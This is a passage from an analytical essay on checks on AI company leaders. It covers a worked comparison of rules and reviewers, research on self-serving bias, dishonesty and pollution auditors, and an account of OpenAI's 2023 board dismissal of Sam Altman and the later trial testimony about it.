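For acting to be worthwhile, his judgement would need to be good enough that more than about 29 per cent of cases are genuine, but only 5 per cent are. If g is the share of genuine cases, acting is worthwhile only when 10g is greater than 4(1 − g), which means that g must exceed 4/14.

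The result is 0 if he keeps the rule perfectly, and 0.4 × −3.3 = −1.32 if he explains it away in 40 per cent of cases.

Now suppose that the leader has no rule but needs a reviewer's consent. The reviewer approves 80 per cent of the genuine cases. If she is careful, she wrongly approves 10 per cent of the false ones, and the result is 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 4, or +0.02. If she shares his bias, she wrongly approves 60 per cent of the false ones, and the result falls to −1.88, which is worse than the leaky rule with no reviewer.

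| Arrangement | Genuine cases acted on | False cases acted on | Average result per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's own judgement | 100% | 100% | −3.30 |
| Rule kept perfectly | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule explained away 40% of the time | 40% | 40% | −1.32 |
| Careful reviewer | 80% | 10% | +0.02 |
| Reviewer who shares the leader's bias | 80% | 60% | −1.88 |
| Leaky rule, then the biased reviewer | 32% | 24% | −0.75 |

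The careful reviewer only just beats the perfect rule. About 30 per cent of the cases she approves are genuine, slightly above the 29 per cent needed. She would do worse than the perfect rule if she wrongly approved more than about 10.5 per cent of the false cases. But hardly anyone keeps a rule perfectly, and even quite a bad reviewer can improve on a leader who makes exceptions for himself. She does better than the leaky rule as long as she wrongly approves fewer than about 45 per cent of the false cases.

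The last row combines two weak safeguards. The leader's rule stops 60 per cent of the cases before they reach the biased reviewer, who stops some of the rest. Together, the safeguards still leave a loss, but a smaller one than either leaves alone.

The comparison also depends on the stakes. If the loss from a false case were 100 instead of 4, the careful reviewer's result would be −9.1, because she still lets one false case in ten through. A flat ban would do much better, at 0, if the leader kept it. For ordinary decisions, the ban does worst. If 40 per cent of cases were genuine and the loss from a false one were 4 again, the careful reviewer would yield +2.96, the leader alone +1.6 and a perfectly kept ban still 0.

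A leader who believes that humanity's future depends on his company might object that a genuine case gains 100, not 10, so acting on his own judgement would yield +1.2. The arithmetic would be correct, but the 100 is his own estimate, and a person who overestimates how often he is right may also overestimate how much being right matters. So somebody else should estimate both the odds and the stakes.

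### When the errors are not independent

These results assume that the leader explains the rule away equally often in genuine and false emergencies. He may be better at telling them apart. If he explained it away in 90 per cent of genuine emergencies and 40 per cent of false ones, the leaky rule would yield −1.07 instead of −1.32. He would do worse if he found it easiest to make exceptions when he stood to gain.

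The combined figure of −0.75 also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the leader's. But he will present to her the same argument that persuaded him to break his rule. In the extreme case, the biased reviewer approves everything that gets past his rule, and the result returns to −1.32, the figure without a reviewer.

The same problem affects any plan to add more reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared organisations where two people must both approve a project with those where either can approve it alone. If each person accepts a bad project with probability p, it passes with probability p² when both must approve and p(2 − p) when one approval is enough. Requiring both approvals blocks more bad projects, but also more good ones.

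In the worked example, requiring two biased reviewers to agree improves the result from −1.88 to −1.05, but it stays at −1.88 if the second follows the first. If the leader can take a case refused by one careful reviewer to another, who can approve it alone, the result falls from +0.02 to −0.24. It therefore matters a great deal whether a chief executive can go to the full board after his safety committee refuses him.

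The calculation also assumes that every case reaches the reviewer. If the leader bypasses the reviewer in one case out of five, perhaps by calling a release a "preview", the result drops to −0.64, even with careful review of the other four.

People may also behave differently because the reviewer is there. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it. Suppose the leader becomes less careful for the same reason, and the share of his cases that are genuine falls from 5 to 2 per cent. Even the careful reviewer then yields −0.23. But a leader who has to defend his argument to a sceptic may instead drop the weakest cases before he presents them.

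### Objections to relying on guardians

**Guardians rationalize too.** A director may own shares, admire the founder or share his belief that only this company can be trusted with powerful AI. That belief is the hardest of the three to remove, because people who think the company's mission is mistaken seldom join its board. A guardian's advantage is that the decision usually adds less to her power than to the leader's. However, she may refuse too much, to show that she matters. Refusing everything carries no added penalty in the worked example, where inaction always counts as 0, but it could do serious harm if a delay left patients without a treatment or let a reckless competitor get ahead.

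This is an argument for choosing guardians whose biases differ from the leader's, even if they are no wiser than he is. Because they make different mistakes, they will catch some of his, while a brilliant reviewer who thinks like him may catch hardly any.

**The leader often picks the guardians.** Even if he isn't looking for flatterers, he may choose people whose judgement he respects because they agree with him. Long fixed terms help after the appointment, as Madison said of judges, but they do not undo a bad choice. To guard against one, someone else needs to make at least some of the appointments. The risk then is that the outsiders understand the technology less well and end up approving whatever the staff recommend.

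Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that there is no last checker, "only the next one". *The Federalist No. 51* avoids this endless series by having several bodies watch each other, with different people choosing each. It warns against any self-appointed power that answers to nobody, since such a power may side with the wrong party or turn against everyone. Trustees who choose their own successors come close to being such a power, and they could damage the mission they exist to protect.

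One safeguard is to limit what a guardian can do. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could forbid an act but not run the state. A trustee who can stop a release but cannot order one, sell the company or award herself shares has less to gain from persuading herself that she should step in. She can still do harm by blocking something that should have gone ahead.

Madison doubted that even an absolute veto would work well, because an official might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested giving the weaker branch of government allies by linking it with part of the stronger one. Similarly, a safety officer with a veto is in a stronger position if some directors have already promised to support her, and if she can ask questions and demand more tests before she has to forbid anything.

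**Guardians are slow.** Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, counts timeliness among the things that affect how fallible a decision is, so a careful answer may be bad if it arrives late. If the careful reviewer's delay halved the gain from every genuine case, her result would fall from +0.02 to −0.18.

But slowness does less harm in a decision to stop than in a decision to proceed. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move beyond a preset limit, so nobody has to debate the halt during a panic. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar emergency stop, which would be short and which only an independent body could extend. A safety officer could then pause a release within an hour, and the board could take a week to decide whether she was right. For emergencies in which pausing would itself do harm, the company should decide beforehand which small steps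 the leader may take alone.

### Whether structures need leaders who will obey them

A more basic objection is that a structure works only if the people in it respect it. If a check would block a decision worth years of work, the laboratory can withdraw from the agreement, restructure itself or move the work to another country, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit about their own proposal. If the check depends on the leader's character, it may add little to the restraint that character already provides.

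Madison took part of this objection seriously. He told Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788 that without virtue among the people "no theoretical checks" could make them secure. He was relying on the people who chose the rulers, not asking his audience to trust the rulers themselves. This fits with his essays, since *The Federalist No. 51* calls dependence on the people the primary control on government and the internal checks "auxiliary precautions".

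In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote that even a "race of devils" could organise a state, as long as they could think. Each devil wants general laws for his own protection but is "secretly inclined to make an exception of himself". The task is to set their selfish aims against each other so that they behave in public as if they had no such aims. Kant added that a people gets good morals from a good constitution, not the other way round.

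The inclination Kant describes, to make an exception of oneself, is very close to self-serving rationalization, so his argument suits this problem well. But it has two requirements that an AI company may not meet. First, the devils' powers have to be roughly balanced, whereas a founder may have more votes, more knowledge and more loyal staff than anyone who could oppose him. Second, the devils have to want the laws for their own preservation, and a leader who would give up his good name to save humanity may not care enough about his own preservation.

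An outside check can work even if the leader does not obey it, as long as enough other people do. Aghion and Tirole quote the economist Herbert Simon, who held that a boss has authority only to the extent that workers let him choose what they do. If a board forbids a training run and the chief executive orders it anyway, engineers still have to start the run, and a cloud company has to supply the computers. If they follow him instead of the board, the check fails, even if the board's legal position is perfect.

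A chief executive's character matters more if he created the check and can still overrule it. Aghion and Tirole note that a superior can build a reputation for leaving minor decisions to subordinates, because he deals with them repeatedly and wants them to keep showing initiative. In a single encounter, a promise to defer to them is not credible, and an informed superior overrules them. So if a chief executive has deferred to his safety committee fifty times on small matters, that is only weak evidence of what he will do the one time he believes everything depends on him.

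### A rule against weakening the checks on oneself

If institutional checks depend partly on character, and character is unreliable, a leader could protect them with a personal rule never to reduce the power, information or independence of the people who can stop him. Under this rule he could still disagree with them, argue in public and vote against them, but he could not remove them, cut their budget or keep documents from them.

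Such a rule is narrow. The leader only has to ask whether a proposed change would make it harder for someone to stop him, not whether his power is undue. Breaking the rule also often leaves evidence, since other people notice changes such as a director losing her seat.

The worked example shows why this rule could matter more than a rule about any single release. One false case lowers the result by 4. If the leader replaces the careful reviewer with one who shares his bias, the average result falls by 1.90 in every later case, or a total of 38 over the next twenty. He may never notice the loss, because the new reviewer will agree with him that things are going well.

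But some checks deserve to be weakened. A director may be incompetent, leak secrets to a competitor or block safe and valuable work year after year. A leader who could never change a check would be stuck with every mistake the company made in designing it. The obvious answer is to let him propose a change but require approval from someone else, such as the other guardians or an outside authority. The change could also take effect only after the decisions now in dispute. He could still strengthen a check on his own. These requirements slow good reforms as well as bad ones, but a company can usually wait some months to replace a director. In the meantime, it can suspend her access to secrets if the other directors agree.

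The injunction also leaves some cases unclear. A leader can weaken a committee by leaving a seat empty, giving it more reports than it can read, or moving important decisions outside its remit, and he can call any of these an efficiency. He can also stand aside while investors or employees force a guardian out, then truthfully say that he did nothing. A better version would make him responsible for keeping the check working, which means filling vacancies by a fixed date and refusing any power he would gain from a guardian's departure.

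A leader who follows even this version is still interpreting his own rule, but on a question where other people can more easily see whether he has kept it. The guardians can help by adopting a matching rule never to give up one of their powers at his request while a decision covered by that power is pending. The leader's rule preserves only the checks that already exist, so a founder who has never given anyone the power to stop him can follow it and remain unchecked.

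## Experiments on moral reminders, accountability and auditors

The worked comparison used invented probabilities, but researchers have run experiments on several parts of it. They have tested whether people can correct their own bias, whether thinking about morality makes them more honest, and how an inspector's reports change when the firm he inspects no longer chooses and pays him.

### Bias in bargaining

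People judge what is fair partly by what suits them. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment in which one person had supposedly worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. Participants said how much the second person should receive. The average answer was $35.24 among those cast as the ten-hour worker and $30.29 among those cast as the seven-hour worker.

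The same bias can prolong a dispute. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which participants read identical papers about a lawsuit, played either the plaintiff or the defendant, and predicted how much a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'. The further apart the two sides' predictions were, the more often they failed to settle. Babcock and Loewenstein trace the bias to people evaluating information selectively. They also found it in a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

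Babcock and colleagues then tested a remedy on 98 business students. They paired the students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 claim over a car-motorcycle collision. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If a pair failed to settle, the plaintiff received the judge's award of $30,560. The results counted towards the students' grades. Students also earned a reward for predicting the award accurately, which they risked losing if they overrated their own case. This suggests that the bias was sincere rather than a bargaining tactic.

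In 23 of the 49 pairs, both students read a short warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was about $4,700 in these pairs and $21,800 in the other 26. One of the 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26, and average legal costs were about half as high.

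The list probably mattered more than the warning. When the researchers had earlier told disputants about the bias without asking for a list, neither the bias nor the settlement rate changed. The disputants expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. This supports the claim that a leader can know about self-serving bias and still not correct for it. However, the size of the improvement is uncertain because the study had only 49 pairs, and some students may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted.

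A chief executive could use the same technique by writing down the best reasons for running a safety test in full before he decides to shorten it. The researchers told the students to do this at the right moment, but he would have to remember to do it himself when he already felt convinced. A board could prompt him by refusing to discuss a release until he has handed in his list.

### Moral reminders and honesty pledges

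In 2008 Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed that people cheat enough to profit, but not so much that they stop thinking of themselves as honest. They suggested that people do this partly by not thinking about their moral standards and partly by putting what they did into a more flattering category. If inattention is part of the cause, reminding people of morality should reduce cheating.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, describe how the original team tested a moral reminder on 229 people. Some participants first wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while the others listed ten books they had read in high school. Each participant then received 20 grids of numbers and looked in each for two numbers that added up to exactly 10. Two participants, drawn at random, would receive $10 for every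 grid they reported solving. Half the participants tore out the page of grids and kept it, so nobody could check their claims.

Among participants who could cheat, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. Participants who could not cheat solved about 3.1, whichever list they had written. Recalling the Commandments appeared to have eliminated cheating.

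Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment at 25 laboratories with 5,786 students, using a procedure the original researchers had approved. Their main analysis covered 4,674 students at 19 laboratories. Those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than those who had listed books (95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more). In the original experiment, the Commandments group had claimed 1.45 fewer. The reminder did not clearly work better at laboratories with more religious students. FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records no other attempt to repeat the work.

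The students in the replication may hardly have cheated, which would have left little cheating for a reminder to reduce. Among those who had listed books, the students who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to Medical Xpress (2018), the students may also have known more about research on dishonesty than participants did a decade earlier.

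The researchers therefore made a second comparison, using the original team's method, between the claims of students who could cheat and the verified answers of students who could not. The claims were higher by 0.56 grids after the books and by 0.83 after the Commandments. Some of this gap may come from students who solved a grid but forgot to mark the answer. But even on this measure, which does suggest some cheating, the reminder did not reduce it.

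In a related 2012 paper, a team that included Mazar and Ariely reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020 the same team and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021, after other researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one of its experiments, a study of car insurance customers.

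None of this work directly tests an ethical injunction, because listing the Commandments for two minutes is different from resolving, months in advance, never to do one particular thing. The failures are mainly evidence against weaker measures that a company might adopt because they take little effort, such as reading out a statement of values before a board meeting. Verschuere and colleagues suggest that future experiments try non-religious reminders, such as an honour pledge, and use tasks in which the researchers can be sure who cheated.

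### Answering to other people

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to others. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of research and asked when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

Accountability helps most when people learn about it before they make up their minds. It also helps if they do not know what their audience wants to hear, and if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. People who know their audience's opinion tend to move towards it. If people have already committed themselves, accountability mostly leads them to defend what they did.

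A chief executive who chose his own directors probably knows what they would like to hear. If he has also announced a launch date, he will come to the board meeting with a position to defend. He would think harder if he knew from the start of the project that he would have to explain the testing to a sceptical expert whose opinion he could not predict. Expecting that conversation could help even if it took place after the decision, but it would not give anyone the power to stop him.

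*Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, in which staff from several advertising agencies took part. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A safety officer who reports to a chief executive in a hurry could do the same with her test results.

What people have to account for also matters. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments whose results favour judging people on how they made a decision rather than on how it turned out, and discusses blind spots in that research. A chief executive whose board judges him only on process may learn to complete every required form while ignoring its purpose.

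Rus, van Knippenberg and Wisse reported in 2012 that powerful leaders behaved less selfishly when they had to account for their actions. Studies of leaders are closer to a chief executive's situation than experiments with puzzles and classroom lawsuits, though the leaders in such studies have far less power.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not always protect the people being advised. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised made some allowance for the conflict but not enough, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure. A chief executive's advice about a release may therefore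 still mislead his board even if he tells them that he stands to gain from it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on structure comes from the field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years and studied 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

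The state required each plant to hire a private auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons of the year and sent a report to the regulator. On paper the auditors faced strict rules. They had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, often less than the cost of taking the measurements properly.

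The researchers left about half of the plants under this system. For the other half, which they chose at random, they changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a common pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, without warning.
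4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at some of the plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. The independent measurements put the share at 59 per cent. For nearly three-quarters of the plants, the auditors had reported readings just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

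| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to independent measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants in the reformed group than at the others. The reform therefore did not work by finding more honest auditors.

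Under the old system in Gujarat, about 44 per cent of readings actually broke the limit, and auditors falsely passed 29 per cent of all readings, so on balance they hid about two violations in three. Under the reformed system they hid about one in seven. These rates happen to be close to those in the worked comparison, where the biased reviewer wrongly approved 60 per cent of the false cases and the careful one 10 per cent. The Gujarat results show that changing who chooses, pays and checks a reviewer can be enough to turn a bad one into a fairly good one.

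Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have taken the money without changing how they worked. An AI company that only paid its outside evaluators more would be copying the least promising part of the reform.

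The reformed plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

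Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The way the regulator responded to violations probably explains this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was above ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to pollute less, even if auditors reported them honestly. An independent evaluator of AI models would face the same problem if nobody acted on her findings.

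### From factories and students to chief executives

Most participants in the puzzle experiments were students, who stood to gain very little by lying about a few grids. Larger stakes might make a chief executive more careful, or give him a stronger reason to deceive himself. Experience does not reliably remove the bias. Babcock and colleagues point to evidence of it in seasoned labour negotiators and trial lawyers, and add that a person would need many disappointing verdicts before he blamed his own judgement rather than the judges'. The head of an AI company may never find out clearly whether most of his decisions were right.

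The Gujarat experiment involved real businesses and real penalties, but the auditors who invented readings did so knowingly. Better incentives can persuade such auditors to stop, though they may have less effect on an evaluator who sincerely shares the company's belief that a model is safe.

Pollution is also much easier to check than AI safety. A second team can return to the same chimney about ten days later and measure the same gas with the same equipment. An AI company's board could likewise have outsiders repeat a random sample of the company's safety tests. This would catch invented or selectively reported results, but it would not reveal a danger that the tests don't cover.

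Finally, the auditors in Gujarat made the same kind of judgement many times, and the researchers could average thousands of readings, whereas a leader may face their most important decision only once. A system in which one violation in seven goes unreported is a great improvement for controlling river pollution, but it could still fail to stop a company from releasing an AI model when the release cannot be reversed.

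## A nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive: OpenAI in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and agreed within five days to reinstate him. Formally, they were freer to act against a founder than almost any other board in the technology industry, so the episode is the closest thing to a real test of an external check at a frontier AI company.

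### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that depended on donations. In 2019 it created for-profit subsidiaries, because it needed more money than donors were giving and investors wanted a share of future profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the terms:

- The nonprofit's board continued to oversee the whole organisation.
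- Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.
- The agreement for one subsidiary gave OpenAI's charitable purposes priority over profit, and OpenAI's website advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".
- Investors would not benefit from licences for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

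The cap was generous: Microsoft invested about $13 billion and could have made up to $1.3 trillion before the cap affected it. The board's legal position was a more serious constraint. The nonprofit had no shareholders, so its directors owed their duty to its stated purpose, and investors could not vote them out. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, normally only another director or the attorney general can sue directors for neglecting that duty. The independent directors also held no equity in OpenAI, according to OpenAI (2023).

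Altman cited the board's power over him as a reason to trust the company. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, he said that nobody should trust any one person with this technology and that he thought it was important that the board could fire him.

Most of the people who built OpenAI's systems had moved from the nonprofit to the for-profit side, where part of their pay was equity.

### Five days in November

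By that autumn the board had six members. Altman sat on it with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

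On Friday 17 November the other four voted to remove Altman and demote Brockman (Wade and Bach 2023). The board had six members, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote for a majority. The board announced, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered its work, and that it had lost confidence in him. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

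The directors had expected Brockman to stay on as president. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) listed three more people who left that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, describes much of what happened in private over the weekend. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The directors also talked to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever does not know which side approached the other first. He opposed the idea and recalls Toner as its strongest supporter on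 the board. The talks were very brief because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Talks on Altman's return stalled on Sunday, partly over who would sit on the board. The directors then replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch.

By Monday Microsoft had assured OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for all of them. Employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 people eventually signed, and OODA Loop puts the share at over 90 per cent. Sutskever also signed, and Fortune (2026) reported that he later testified he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

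The staff were also waiting to sell some of their shares. After the dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of such sales and considered revaluing the shares at zero. A sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million at the earlier price had about $2.8 million at the new one.

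Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman returned to the company, but neither regained his board seat at that point. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

### The WilmerHale review

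Taylor and Summers chaired a special committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024 but not a full report. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and collected more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. They traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

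The lawyers were more critical of how the directors had handled the dismissal. The board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the people the company depended on, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to its concerns. After the review, the new board expressed confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

Both main findings can be true, because a board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive it can't trust even if another board could reasonably have kept him. The review therefore did not fully vindicate either side. It was also weaker as evidence because its client was a board created by the deal for Altman's return. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

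### What the directors told the press

Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that the directors had meant to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. She gave more detail on a podcast in May 2024, including her claim that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

Her vote to dismiss Altman is awkward because he had just tried to have her removed from the board, according to a Bloomberg report that OODA Loop cites. He reportedly did so after she co-wrote a research paper in October 2023 that contained some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Sutskever's deposition supports part of this account. He said that the paper praised Anthropic, that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and that he had at one point supported her removal.

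### What witnesses said under oath

The fullest accounts come from a lawsuit. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now competes with it, sued Altman and the company in 2024, claiming that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI replied that he had wanted a for-profit structure himself and had sued only after failing to gain control. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Testimony under oath is better evidence than an interview because witnesses risk punishment for lying, but they can still misremember or repeat rumours.

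Toner testified that no single event had led to the dismissal. The directors had seen "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to their oversight, Fortune reported. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, she repeated under oath that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and said this had not surprised her because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

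McCauley testified by video. According to Piedmont Exedra, she had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist investor pressure, but the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By 2023 the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described a series of crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour, and complaints from senior staff about a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty.

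Murati gave similar recorded testimony, saying that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman denied the central charge, telling the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He called himself honest and trustworthy and said there had been misunderstandings. He also criticised how the directors had removed him, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

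Sutskever had put the case against Altman in writing before the vote. He told the court that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", Reuters reported. In his deposition he said he had not exactly been planning it, because it had not seemed feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession, for unrelated reasons. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman all along, but its use of that power depended on chance vacancies.

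Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors, probably of D'Angelo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a self-deleting form, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

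OpenAI's lawyer then questioned Sutskever about his evidence. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. The memo claimed that Altman had lost an earlier job, as head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he had not checked with that executive. The memo also named several other people who could confirm or deny its stories. Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to speak to the ones the lawyer asked about, and as far as he knew, no other director had spoken to them either.

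One allegation bears directly on safety. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Sutskever's memo included a version of this story. In his deposition, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it. At the time, he had thought he knew because of second-hand accounts. He said such accounts should have led to further investigation, but he did not say the story was false.

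Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who had by then earned at least $300,000 for his work on the case. Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board should not tolerate a leader who skips a safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe, or who fails to give the board complete and reliable information. But he was asked to assume that Musk's version of the facts was true, so his testimony about what a board should do with good evidence does not show that OpenAI's board had such evidence.

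### Why the legal power was not enough

*Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, a post on Columbia's CLS Blue Sky Blog, draws the lesson for company directors that the board is legally responsible for the company and the chief executive acts as its delegate, so serious doubts about his candour can be grounds for dismissal. Almost nobody disputed that OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman, which Aghion and Tirole would call formal authority. But the directors had little real authority, meaning effective control over the decision.

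Before the dismissal, the directors lacked information because they depended on Altman to tell them what the company was doing. If Toner's account is right, they could miss even its most important product launch. After the dismissal, they needed cooperation from people who could refuse.

| What OpenAI needed | Who could withhold it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful decision on who leads it | The directors | They dismissed Altman, then agreed to his return |
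| Skilled labour | The staff | Over 90 per cent threatened to leave |
| Computing power | Microsoft | Altman had earlier said that losing it would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work |
| Buyers for employees' shares | Outside investors | Investors began pulling out of share sales |

Microsoft's offer of jobs mattered more than any threat the company could have made, because it let hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to leave together and continue their work at Microsoft. Without the offer, they would have had to look for jobs separately. Companies were competing hard for AI developers, so the employees would have found work, but their teams would have scattered.

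The offer also weakened the directors' last resort, which was to let the company collapse. A board devoted to a mission can, in principle, do this if the alternative is worse for humanity. Toner's remark to the executives was harsh, but a board that rules out collapse in advance will lose to anyone who can credibly threaten the company. In November 2023, though, a collapse would probably not have stopped the work, because many of the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, under directors elected by Microsoft's shareholders and with no nonprofit above them. Even a director who cared only about safety could have decided that giving way was less harmful.

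### Employees paid in shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a theory of why the staff and Microsoft sided against the board. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the way companies shed their social aims under pressure from the stock market. In their example, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and make it more profitable by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that his decision will hardly affect the result, so he doesn't feel responsible and sells at the higher price. Managers who foresee this start polluting before any bid, to keep their jobs.

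OpenAI had protected its board against shareholders of this kind. But it had little besides future profits with which to pay for scarce talent and computing power, so it gave its employees and Microsoft a claim on those profits. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares or complain, but superstakeholders can also stop doing work that the company cannot replace.

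Employees with large shareholdings have more reason to favor risk than those on a fixed salary, who gain little if a big risk succeeds and may lose their jobs if it fails. In most industries the fear of unemployment would still restrain shareholding employees, but OpenAI's researchers could easily find other jobs. A company that pays its employees this way can therefore rely on them less to speak up for caution.

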